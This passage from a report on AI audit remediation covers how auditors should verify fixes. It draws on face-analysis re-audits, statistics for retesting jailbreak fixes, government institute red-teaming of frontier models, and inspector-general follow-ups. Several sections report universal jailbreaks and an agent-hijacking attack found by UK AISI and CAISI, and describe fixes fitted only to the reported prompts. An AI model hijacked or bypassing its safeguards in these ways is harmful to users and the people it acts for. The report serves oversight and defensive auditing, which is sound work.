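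An auditor using this standard can conclude only that the weakness still exists or that it no longer exists, not that it is mostly fixed. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. This rule about restrictions would be a good one for AI audits, where a developer might allow a retest of the public model but refuse one of the internal version.

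The standard is less suitable for company-wide problems. The PCAOB suggests leaving those to the full annual audit, because it is hard to list every objective they affect. For example, retesting a single control could not close a finding that managers routinely overrule safety staff.

### A re-audit of face-analysis software

Published retests of commercial AI products are rare, and an early one is still among the most informative. Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, first tested the products in May 2017. They came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++), and classified faces in photographs as male or female. The test photographs showed parliamentarians, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people and of men and women. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

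The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, without naming any company in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took a little over six months.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on 21 August 2018. They used the same photographs and closely followed the original procedure, so any change in the error rates should have come from the products. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each product classified worst and best.

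| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three audited companies had clearly improved, most of all for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate of any group in every product. A finding worded "the error rate for darker-skinned women is too high" could perhaps have been closed for Microsoft, but not for IBM, whose product still misclassified about one in six of them.

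In its own replication of the audit, IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. An auditor who accepted IBM's figure would have thought the problem about five times smaller than it was for a customer who used all the answers. The measure to use in a retest should therefore be in the schedule before the work starts.

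The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that the audit caused the improvement, because those two companies' 2018 products performed more like the audited companies' old versions than their new ones. But this wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have been improving too, from a worse start. The researchers also chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because police were using its software. Still, it's unlikely that three companies would improve this much within months of a public audit by coincidence.

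A follow-up study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), shows the limits of retesting the same task. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities to test Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Amazon had by then also been through a public audit and released a new version, while no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The gap in gender classification between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, against 19.1 for Clarifai. The gap in age estimation, which nobody had audited, was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

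Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may only push companies to fix the tasks that auditors test. The age result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all three products were much worse at age overall, and software that is right 99.9% of the time can't have a large gap between groups. In addition, Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, although nobody had audited it. The results still show that a successful retest on gender was very little evidence of how well a product handled age.

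### Fixes fitted to the reported cases

The same thing can happen within a single task. Suppose an auditor sends 400 harmful requests to a model and it complies with 12 of them, or 3%. The developer adds those 12 requests to a block list. The auditor sends the same 400 requests again, and the model complies with none.

The fix changes almost nothing for anyone who words a request differently. If the auditor sent 400 new requests of the same kind, about 12 would still succeed, and the chance of none succeeding would be about one in 200,000 (0.97⁴⁰⁰). Testing with new requests would therefore almost certainly expose a useless fix that repeating the original test would almost certainly pass, and it would take about the same effort.

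A developer can end up testing a fix on the same cases used to build it without cheating. The reported cases are the best description it has of the problem, so engineers naturally use them for both. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company improved its monitoring for biological misuse by "improving and measuring it against" a set of attacks found by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This was a sensible way to repair known weaknesses, but the measurement alone couldn't show how the monitoring would do against an attack that nobody had found yet.

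Repeating the reported cases can make a fix look successful when nothing has changed, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If an unchanged model complies with a particular request 20% of the time, it has an 80% chance of passing a single retest. The auditor would have to send that request 14 times to bring the model's chance of passing every retest below 5%.

The reported cases are still useful for rejecting a bad fix quickly. If one of them gets through, the auditor can stop and send the fix back. If none do, the auditor should move on to requests the developer hasn't seen, including some harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would pass any test made only of harmful requests, and the developer would soon have to loosen it again for its customers.

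### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model complies with a fraction *p* of harmful requests. The chance that it refuses *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on the failure rate because, if the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect score on *n* tests would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

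If 300 trials produce no failures, the auditor can report a failure rate below 1%. Reporting a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials with no failures. Even with no failures, the 30 surprise drills in the rewritten schedule would only support reporting a rate below 10%.

If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to support "below 1%".

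The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. An auditor may write 30 different attacks and have a model reword each one ten times, making 300 requests. If all ten versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 30 trials would and supports a bound closer to 10%. Testing 30 new attacks would then add more evidence than testing 3,000 new wordings of the existing ones.

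When there are thousands of answers, another model usually classifies each one as harmful or not. If this grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and 300 trials with no detected failures support only "below 2%". The auditor can estimate the grader's miss rate by mixing in answers already known to be harmful.

Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence that the fix works. A fix with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 fresh trials without a failure. If the developer submits five such fixes, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. An auditor could reasonably ask for more trials by the fifth attempt. The test requests should also be new each time, because the developer will have studied the ones that got past earlier fixes.

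Whether a 1% bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on who is sending the requests. The bound applies only to the kinds of request the auditor sampled, and an attacker will look for kinds the auditor left out. Even with the sampled kinds, someone who makes 300 independent attempts on a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. For the biological weapons filter, the auditor would therefore also want to know whether the developer notices and bans a user after the first few attempts.

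Rare events need a different approach. If the review committee handles eight releases in a year without a mistake, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on its error rate, which is too high to be reassuring. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials.) Waiting for more releases would take years, so it makes more sense to try to get dummy models past the committee, and to use the eight real decisions as evidence that people follow the process when they are busy.

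### Why an update can void the result

The 300 trials measure one system with particular weights, instructions, filters and settings. If the developer changes any of these, the failure rate may change, and the old trials put no limit on the new rate. For example, an update intended to make a model better at programming could also make it easier to fool with a harmful request disguised as code.

The retest result still has some value after a small update, since similar systems often behave similarly. But the auditor can no longer state the 95% bound, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which updates will leave the system's behavior similar. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold. For a retest, the first condition should be the exact version and settings tested.

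Some fixes are more fragile than others. The rule in the release tool doesn't depend on which model is being released, so its test result still holds for a new model, but not for a new research cluster. A sandbox is more fragile when the model changes, because a more capable model could find a way out that its predecessor missed, even if the sandbox itself is the same. For model behaviour, the practical approach is to automate the fresh tests and run them on every update before release, using a supply of requests that only the auditor holds.

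### Retests by government institutes

Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), regularly test frontier models before or around release, by agreement with the developers. Public accounts of their work vary widely in how much they reveal about whether a fix worked.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. By combining them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, CAISI built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day, but mentions no retest by CAISI. A public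 notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements, so the public evidence for this fix is OpenAI's own statement. A retest would have been easy, because CAISI already had a working attack with a known success rate. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten attempts all failing would have been only about one in a thousand.

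UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards went much further. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its team attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The two teams met roughly weekly. UK AISI had versions of the models with some guardrails removed, could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and tested with OpenAI's account-banning system turned off. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

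According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on everything took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. These fresh tests, run by a team with better access than an attacker would have, confirm that the system as a whole improved, but not that each of the dozen or so repairs works. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement, in which CAISI and UK AISI each tested several successive versions of the classifiers that block misuse of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

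UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a method of getting past the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It took them six hours, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version UK AISI received kept it from checking whether the final safeguards worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI was right to publish this, because it let readers know that the fix was unconfirmed.

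The same problem can return in a model's next version. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, although OpenAI had dealt with the specific attacks reported to it.

If every round of testing produces a new jailbreak, a finding worded "the safeguards can be bypassed" may never close. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. Effort is therefore a more useful measure than whether a jailbreak exists. The auditor and developer could agree that the finding closes if a skilled team with a set level of access finds no universal jailbreak in, say, 200 hours. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, but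 a developer could meet it, and the next auditor could repeat the test.

### Whether an outsider has to do the checking

Few auditors will have as much time or access as UK AISI, so developers will probably ask them to rely on checks by the company's internal auditors. US bank supervisors have just moved toward relying on banks' internal auditors, and they disagree about whether this was wise.

When a bank examiner finds a serious problem, the supervisor issues a "matter requiring attention" that the bank has to fix. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used to close a concern only after confirming for itself that the fix was effective and sustainable, unless a change in the bank's circumstances had removed the concern (*Matters Requiring Attention*, 2014). If the bank had made the fix but too little time had passed to show that it would last,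 the concern stayed open as "pending validation".

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told examiners to stop repeating a bank's validation of its fixes unless the bank's internal audit had an unsatisfactory rating. It also told them to stop keeping findings open to see whether a fix would last. The Fed replaced this text with a slightly stricter version in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells examiners to assess internal audit's validation first and rely on it if it is satisfactory. Examiners validate the fix themselves if internal audit is ineffective, doesn't exist or hasn't checked the fix.

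The OCC now has much the same policy. Its *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires examiners to "substantially rely" on validation by an internal audit function with a satisfactory rating, though they can ask for limited extra information if they have specific concerns about the area. Examiners may not close a matter until someone has validated that the fix is effective, so neither agency allows closure based on a plan alone.

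The main argument for this policy is that it avoids duplicated work. Internal auditors typically allow up to 90 days to test a bank's fix, according to ACAMS Today, a trade publication. If examiners then repeat the tests, the bank waits twice and the examiners have less time for more dangerous problems. The policy also gives banks a reason to pay for good internal audit, because findings close more slowly at banks where it is weak. In an older policy statement, the Federal Reserve had already linked its reliance on a bank's internal auditors to how effective they were.

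In a November 2025 speech, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) objected that relying on internal auditors to validate fixes would in effect let banks decide for themselves when to lift a supervisor's finding. He cited the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agency had let the companies' internal auditors validate fixes and had sometimes accepted the results without checking. In 2018 its inspector general warned that this could impair the agency's assessments. Barr also noted that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026, which would leave fewer people to notice when an internal auditor has been too lenient.

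The April text partly addresses this by requiring examiners to assess the validation before relying on it. How much that helps depends on whether they rerun any of the tests or only read the paperwork. Barr also describes a risk without citing a particular failed fix that got through. The new policies are too recent to know how many closed findings will recur.

For AI, the argument against relying on internal audit is stronger at present. The banking policies depend on a supervisor having rated the internal audit function, and no supervisor does this at AI developers. Bank examiners can also punish a bank whose internal auditors misled them, because they return year after year, but an AI auditor on a single contract doesn't have that opportunity.

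The PCAOB standard lets an outside auditor combine their own testing with other people's. In its example, a company has failed to reconcile its bank accounts at 50 subsidiaries. The checks involve little judgment, so the auditor can use other people's testing to a moderate extent if those people are competent and objective. The auditor personally tests the central controls and a few subsidiaries, retests some of the work done by others, and reviews the results for the rest. If the company had only one cash account, the auditor would do most of the testing alone.

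An AI auditor could divide the work in a similar way. If the release rule applies to 50 clusters, internal audit could try a dummy model on all of them, and the outside auditor could repeat five of those attempts and test a few more clusters without warning. The outside auditor should do the main tests of the biological weapons filter, because testing it takes a lot of judgment.

The banking agencies' other change, closing a finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts, is harder to copy in AI safety audits. It is fair to a bank that has done the work, and it stops examiners from keeping a matter open indefinitely. But some controls have to run for a while before anyone can tell whether they work, and AI safeguards are often easy to loosen later. The October 2025 text included an instruction to monitor the fix after closure. The April 2026 text omits that instruction and has examiners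 issue a new finding if the fix "turns out not to be sustainable", which they can discover only if someone keeps checking it.

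## How gaps stay open and out of sight after closure

There are no figures for how often promised fixes go unfinished in frontier AI. The best evidence comes from US inspectors general, who followed up on problems at nursing homes, the IRS, food facilities and Boeing. They often found that the problem remained or that nobody could show it had been fixed.

### Nursing homes

State agencies inspect American nursing homes on behalf of the federal government. When an inspector finds a deficiency, the home usually has to submit a correction plan, and the state agency is then supposed to verify the correction before certifying that the home complies with federal rules. An AI auditor with a remediation schedule is in much the same position as a state agency that has received a plan but hasn't yet verified the correction.

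The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed nine of these agencies. For each agency, it randomly sampled 100 deficiencies from a single year between 2012 and 2016, 70 of them less serious and 30 more serious, and searched the agency's files for evidence that someone had verified the correction. According to HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019), two agencies had verified corrections as required. The other seven lacked sufficient evidence for 326 of their 700 sampled deficiencies (47%), including 60% of the less serious ones and 15% of the more serious ones.

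Six of the seven agencies routinely accepted a correction plan as proof of compliance for less serious deficiencies. In one such case, a nursing assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home wrote that it had dismissed the assistant and trained its staff, but the state agency had no record of the dismissal and no sign-in sheets from the training. Two field offices at one agency also accepted plans for some deficiencies that had harmed a resident.

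The agencies all worked under the same federal rules, yet the number of unverified corrections ranged from 4 to 83 per 100. Unclear instructions were partly to blame. The federal manual describes a correction plan as the home's "allegation of compliance", which suggests that somebody should check it. In 2013, officials at the federal agency in charge told HHS OIG that states were expected to gather enough information to show that the home had corrected the deficiency. But in 2018 the agency's officials said that a state could verify a less serious correction from the plan alone. An AI audit rule that required auditors to "verify" fixes without saying how would probably produce the same spread.

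The 47% is the share of corrections with no proof that anyone checked them. Many of the homes involved presumably did the work, and some agencies may have checked it but lost the evidence, since three agencies had trouble with the computer system that stored it. Somebody would have to examine the corrections to learn how often the work wasn't done.

### The tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records each promised fix in a Treasury database and closes the entry once managers certify that the fix is complete. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) has repeatedly checked some of these closed entries to see whether the fix exists and, where it can, whether the fix works.

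TIGTA's *Controls Continue to Need Improvement* (2018) examined 23 closed cybersecurity fixes and found that the IRS had not fully carried out 10 of them (43%). Nine were partly done, and one did not address the weakness at all. Another TIGTA audit that year found that 4 of 20 closed fixes (20%) were incomplete. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2020) found that 4 of 15 (27%) were incomplete and that the IRS had completed two of the other 11 only after closing them. TIGTA's 2024 report of the same title found that 1 of 20 (5%) was incomplete.

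Some of this apparently steady improvement is probably real, but part of it could come from which fixes TIGTA chose to examine. It selected all of these samples by judgment, and in 2020 and 2024 it picked fixes for higher-risk problems, so the percentages can't be projected onto everything the IRS closed.

The 5% also leaves out a fix that the IRS completed but that didn't work. The IRS had promised to assess and record the risks of running outdated software. It wrote the policies, set up an internal site for the purpose and closed the entry in September 2021. In March 2024 TIGTA found 939 outdated pieces of software on the network, but the IRS could produce a recorded risk decision for only three. A reviewer who only looked for the promised policies and site would have passed this fix.

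The IRS had been warned about reviews of that kind. In 2013 TIGTA recommended that it periodically audit its closed fixes to make sure they were complete. The IRS set up monthly reviews of the closure paperwork, reported that it had implemented the recommendation, and closed it. Five years later, TIGTA concluded that the IRS had not fully implemented the recommendation, because the internal guidance covered what documents a closure needed but did not tell reviewers to evaluate whether the fix was complete. An AI developer's internal audit team could easily make the same mistake, because checking that every closed finding has a signed form is much quicker than checking that every fix is complete.

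### Food facilities

HHS OIG has also studied what happens after the FDA finds significant violations at American food facilities. The FDA usually responds with an "advisory action", such as a warning letter, which relies on the company to correct violations voluntarily.

HHS OIG's *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017) covers 2011 to 2015. The FDA reinspected 766 facilities after an advisory action and found significant violations again at about one in five. At roughly three-quarters of those, the violations were identical to the earlier ones, so about 15% of the reinspected facilities still had, or again had, the same problem. At one plant, rainwater leaked through the roof above the food and inspectors found *Listeria*, a potentially fatal bacterium. The FDA sent a warning letter, but three more inspections over the next two years showed that the company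 had not corrected the violations.

HHS OIG looked at all 766 facilities the FDA went back to, rather than a sample. But the FDA never returned after 17% of the significant violations. The one-in-five figure is too high for the group as a whole if inspectors went first to the companies they trusted least, and it could be too low if they went where it was convenient.

The FDA's follow-up later got slower. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) examined 769 significant violations from 2017 to 2023 and found that the FDA had not reinspected within a year in about 60% of cases, up from almost half in the earlier period. In 8% of cases, it had not returned at all. The pandemic explains some of the delay. The FDA's strict rule for closing warning letters is good, but a company can keep selling food under an open letter as long as no inspector comes.

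### Nobody looks for a closed finding

A closed finding disappears from the list that managers work through, and nothing prompts them to look at it again. One of the partly completed IRS fixes was an automated tool to inventory computer equipment. The IRS deployed a tool and later retired it. When TIGTA checked, the replacements were not yet in place, but the fix was still listed as closed. If it had been listed as open, managers would at least have had a reason to ask what would replace the retired tool.

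Boeing had a similar experience with a supplier. New parts are supposed to go through a first article inspection, which tests whether a production process can make parts that match the design. In 2013 Boeing identified major concerns about how one supplier followed this requirement. It accepted the supplier's changes and considered the issue closed in December 2014. Nearly two years later, the supplier carried out its first such inspection on a section of the 787's fuselage, after it had already made 533 of those sections. By November 2022 it had tried three times without a fully successful inspection.

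The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) gives this account in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), with the qualification that the 2013 concerns did not involve the fuselage sections. Boeing may have been right to close the issue for the parts it had looked at. But the underlying problem was how the supplier handled inspections, and nobody seems to have asked whether that had changed elsewhere.

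A gap that returns after closure may also get a new number and look like a new problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees Boeing, requires its inspectors to take tougher action on repeat violations. But their software gives them no easy way to find earlier violations of the same kind, so they rely on memory. Inspectors also have to label each violation "isolated" or "systemic", using vague definitions, and the FAA did not require Boeing to look for the root cause of violations they considered isolated. Of 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years, inspectors labelled three systemic. They labelled a fault in a set of work instructions isolated even though Boeing used those instructions on every aircraft.

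The same could easily happen with AI models. Suppose an auditor finds in March that users can get past a model's safeguards by disguising a request as fiction, and closes the finding when the developer promises a new filter. In September another auditor finds the same weakness in the next model, and also closes the finding because the developer plans to fix it. The developer's records now list two findings that were each closed within weeks, although the same gap has been open for six months.

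### Dates slip

A remediation date is useful only if someone notices when it passes. FAA inspectors enter Boeing's estimated completion dates into their system, but mostly inside attached files. To ask for more time, Boeing sends a letter, which an inspector uploads. The system has no field for when Boeing must next act or how many extensions the FAA has granted, so inspectors keep track with spreadsheets and calendar reminders. DOT OIG points out that they can't manage the deadlines effectively this way.

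Those cases were still open. Once a finding is closed on the basis of a remediation plan, a developer that falls behind doesn't have to request more time in writing.

Such a delay can last for years, as one IRS case shows. The IRS had promised to deal with certain security vulnerabilities within its own time limits, and it closed the entry in November 2020 after updating a procedure and a desk guide. TIGTA reviewed security scans from 2023 and found that 14 of 23 items (the published report redacts what they were) had passed the 60-day limit. The IRS then wrote a new plan with a completion date of October 2025, almost five years after it had recorded the problem as fixed. Had the entry stayed open, it would have been listed as long overdue.

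### People and systems change

The person who promised a fix may leave, or may think it is now somebody else's job. The IRS had agreed to recheck a set of items every year (the published report also redacts what these were). Managers later misunderstood which team was responsible, and the checks stopped for a period. Sixteen of the items dated from after the IRS had closed the entry. Ten of these had come due for a check, and according to TIGTA, nobody had ever checked any of the ten. The hypothetical developer's fix already missed a research cluster on the day it was finished, whereas the IRS's gap grew afterwards, as new items appeared that nobody had been assigned to check.

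Staff turnover can also make a real fix look like a missing one. TIGTA's *Agency-wide Shared Services Implemented Corrective Actions Associated With Prior Recommendations* reports that the IRS trained its purchasing staff on new rules, as promised, but kept no details of the training, and the employees responsible had left by the time the auditors asked for evidence. An auditor who returns to an AI developer after a year should expect some cases like this. If the only engineer who understood a monitoring change has left, the company may be unable to show that it made the change.

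A system can also change before anyone verifies the fix. In its 2024 audit, TIGTA could not test two of the 20 fixes because the IRS was altering the systems involved. This was a minor problem at the IRS, but it would be more common at a frontier developer because models change so often. If the current model passed a test, nobody would know whether the promised fix had worked or the new model had never had the fault. For most purposes that is fine, since the gap is gone either way, but the developer would not learn whether its repairs can be trusted.

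### Auditors lose leverage

An auditor who has closed a finding has little leverage to get it fixed. The FDA's record suggests that legal powers would only partly solve this problem. The agency can seize food, suspend a facility's registration and, since 2011, order recalls, but it often fails to press for corrections. Between 2011 and 2015, it took judicial or administrative enforcement action in response to only about 5% of significant violations, and it took no advisory or enforcement action for 22%. An outside AI auditor whose contract has ended is in a much weaker position, because the developer can ignore its requests for updates.

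Overseers also depend on companies for information. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 FAA cases about its violations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The FAA encourages this by waiving penalties if the company reports promptly and fixes the problem. The arrangement is sensible because inspectors would otherwise miss many of these violations. But it also gives the overseer some reason to stay on good terms with the company, and one easy way to do that is to avoid questioning a fix the company considers finished.

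### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to please it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies, reports that almost none of the companies obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The institute considers outside testers' independence limited because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay them. These payments are evidence of a conflict of interest, but the institute doesn't identify a tester who softened a result because of it.

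An auditor who wanted to please a client could do so more safely by closing findings on the basis of a schedule than by changing them. Access logs or test results may later expose an omitted finding. Accepting a schedule only requires the auditor to believe that the developer will do what it promises, and that belief is hard to prove wrong at the time. Suppose an auditor records 12 findings, accepts 12 schedules and reports all 12 findings as closed. Without either party lying, the developer gets a better overall result, and the auditor saves the cost of 12 retests and can defend each decision separately.

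Different payment arrangements would help, but vague definitions and a habit of treating each case separately can produce lenient results even when the inspected company doesn't pay the inspectors. Boeing doesn't pay the FAA's inspectors, yet they labelled 104 of 107 violations isolated. They also accepted the same root cause at least three times for repeat violations at one supplier. That cause was an inherited "mindset" in the way the aircraft was built, but the corrective actions the FAA accepted were changes to inspections.

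### The requirement changes

A company can also remove a gap by rewriting the rule. The Illinois Act, for example, lets a developer rewrite its own framework. The company may do this years after the auditor closed the finding, and the next auditor will then have no gap to find.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

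As far as anyone knows, the companies did not make these changes to get rid of audit findings. There is also a serious argument that if a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the world could be less safe. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training the most powerful models. Still, the changes would affect an audit in the same way whatever the motive. Suppose an auditor finds in 2027 that a developer kept training a model past a limit at which its framework required a pause. The developer promises better procedures, and the auditor closes the finding. If the developer then changes "will pause" to "will consider pausing", the auditor could see it do the same thing in 2028 and record no deviation.

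Vague rules make this even easier, because a developer can reinterpret them instead of amending them. The institute found that companies' danger thresholds are rarely quantitative. If a framework requires "strong" safeguards above some level of capability, the developer can decide next year that its existing safeguards are strong, and anyone who compares the two versions of the framework will see no change.

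### Silicon Valley Bank

Keeping findings open does not fix them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had warned the bank about serious weaknesses, including in its preparation for a sudden loss of deposits. On 9 March depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The review criticised the bank's managers but also concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix known problems quickly.

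The bank had also made one risk look smaller without reducing it, by changing the assumptions in its model of how rising interest rates would affect it. This resembles a developer rewriting its framework, except that the supervisors' findings stayed on the list throughout.

HHS OIG's recommendations to the FDA are a slower example. In 2010, HHS OIG recommended that the FDA make sure facilities with significant violations correct them. The FDA still had not implemented this by 2017, when HHS OIG recommended timely follow-up inspections. HHS OIG repeated the 2017 recommendation in 2025. The FDA agreed both times, but HHS OIG still lists all four of its 2025 recommendations as open and unimplemented, with the next update expected in January 2027.

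Keeping the findings open in these cases gave supervisors a reason to act and let investigators see afterwards who had known what. Supervisors at the bank still acted too slowly. These benefits are real but smaller than advocates of keeping everything open tend to assume, so those who favour closure on plan have a fair objection. Someone with the authority and time must still pursue each open finding, which is harder when the list is long.

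### What a register of 40 findings leaves out

Suppose that an auditor records 40 findings at an AI developer. The auditor closes 30 on plan and keeps 10 open. The developer never carries out a quarter of the 30 promised fixes. The register shows 10 open findings, but the expected number of real gaps is

10 + (0.25 × 30) = 17.5

A board member reading the register would think that the company had dealt with 75% of its problems, when the expected figure is 56%. For every four gaps the register shows as open, another three are marked closed but are still open.

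The 7.5 hidden gaps are an average. If each fix independently has a one-in-four chance of never happening, the actual number would usually be between 3 and 12. The chance that all 30 fixes happen and the register is right is about one in 5,600 (0.75³⁰). In practice, failures would often come in groups, because one reorganisation or departing manager can stop several fixes at once. That would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

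The inspectors general's results can replace the invented quarter:

| Source of the rate | Fixes that failed | Hidden gaps among the 30 | Expected real gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, 2024 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| HHS OIG, 2017 (food facilities) | About one in five (20%) | 6 | 16 |
| TIGTA, 2018 (smaller sample) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 | 16 |
| The invented example | A quarter (25%) | 7.5 | 17.5 |
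| TIGTA, 2020 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 | 18 |
| TIGTA, 2018 (larger sample) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 | 23 |

At the highest rate, more than half of the real gaps would be missing from the register. Even at the lowest rate, the register would have only about a 21% chance of being completely accurate (0.95³⁰).

The nursing home figure of 47% is the share of corrections that nobody could show they had verified, so it doesn't belong in this table. It is more useful for estimating how many findings an auditor might close without a check. If AI auditors behaved like the seven state agencies, they would close about 19 of the 40 findings without a check, and if one in four of those fixes had failed, about five gaps would stay hidden. If they behaved like the most lenient agency, they would close 33 without a check, and about eight gaps would stay hidden at the same failure rate.

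There are several reasons to doubt that these rates apply to AI developers, and some are reasons to think the table is too pessimistic. Nearly all of the incomplete IRS fixes were partly done, so the remaining gaps may have been smaller than the original ones. TIGTA also tended to pick difficult, high-risk cases. The IRS runs a lot of old software, while a frontier developer can sometimes change a release tool for the whole company in an afternoon.

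Other differences make failure more likely, and the most important is the timing of closure. The IRS closed its entries after managers certified the work as finished. Closure on plan happens before the work is done, and often before it starts, so more of the fixes will probably fail. IRS managers also knew that TIGTA might come back, as it repeatedly did, whereas many AI developers have never had an auditor return to check an old finding. Some AI fixes also depend on research that may not succeed, which is rarely true of installing a security update on a server. On balance, 5% would be an optimistic assumption for a developer with no record of finishing its fixes.

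Instead of continuing to rely on the tax agency's rate, an auditor could have 10 of the 30 closed findings picked at random and retested a year later. If eight of the 30 fixes had never happened, the chance that the sample would miss all eight is only about 2%. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is well below a quarter, but much weaker evidence that every fix was in place. If two fixes were missing, the sample would miss both about 44% of the time, and one of them could be for the most important finding. The auditor should therefore retest the most dangerous findings individually and use the random sample for the rest.

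## Recording, publishing and reopening findings

The invented register of 40 findings had only two statuses, open and closed, so 30 accepted plans looked like finished fixes. Six statuses would prevent this. The table's last column gives the nearest label used by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and has issued more than 13,000 safety recommendations since 1967.

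| Status | When it applies | Does the gap count as open? | Nearest NTSB label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open without plan | The auditor has recorded the gap but has no current schedule for fixing it | Yes | Open, Await Response |
| Open with accepted plan | The auditor has accepted a schedule and the due date is still ahead | Yes | Open, Acceptable Response |
| Reported fixed, awaiting verification | The developer reports that the work is complete, but nobody independent has checked it | Yes | Closed, Acceptable Action |
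| Verified closed | The fix has passed an independent check | No | None |
| Risk accepted | A named person has decided to leave the gap unfixed, with reasons and an expiry date | Yes | Closed, Unacceptable Action |
| Superseded | A newer finding covers the whole gap | Under the newer finding | Closed, Superseded |

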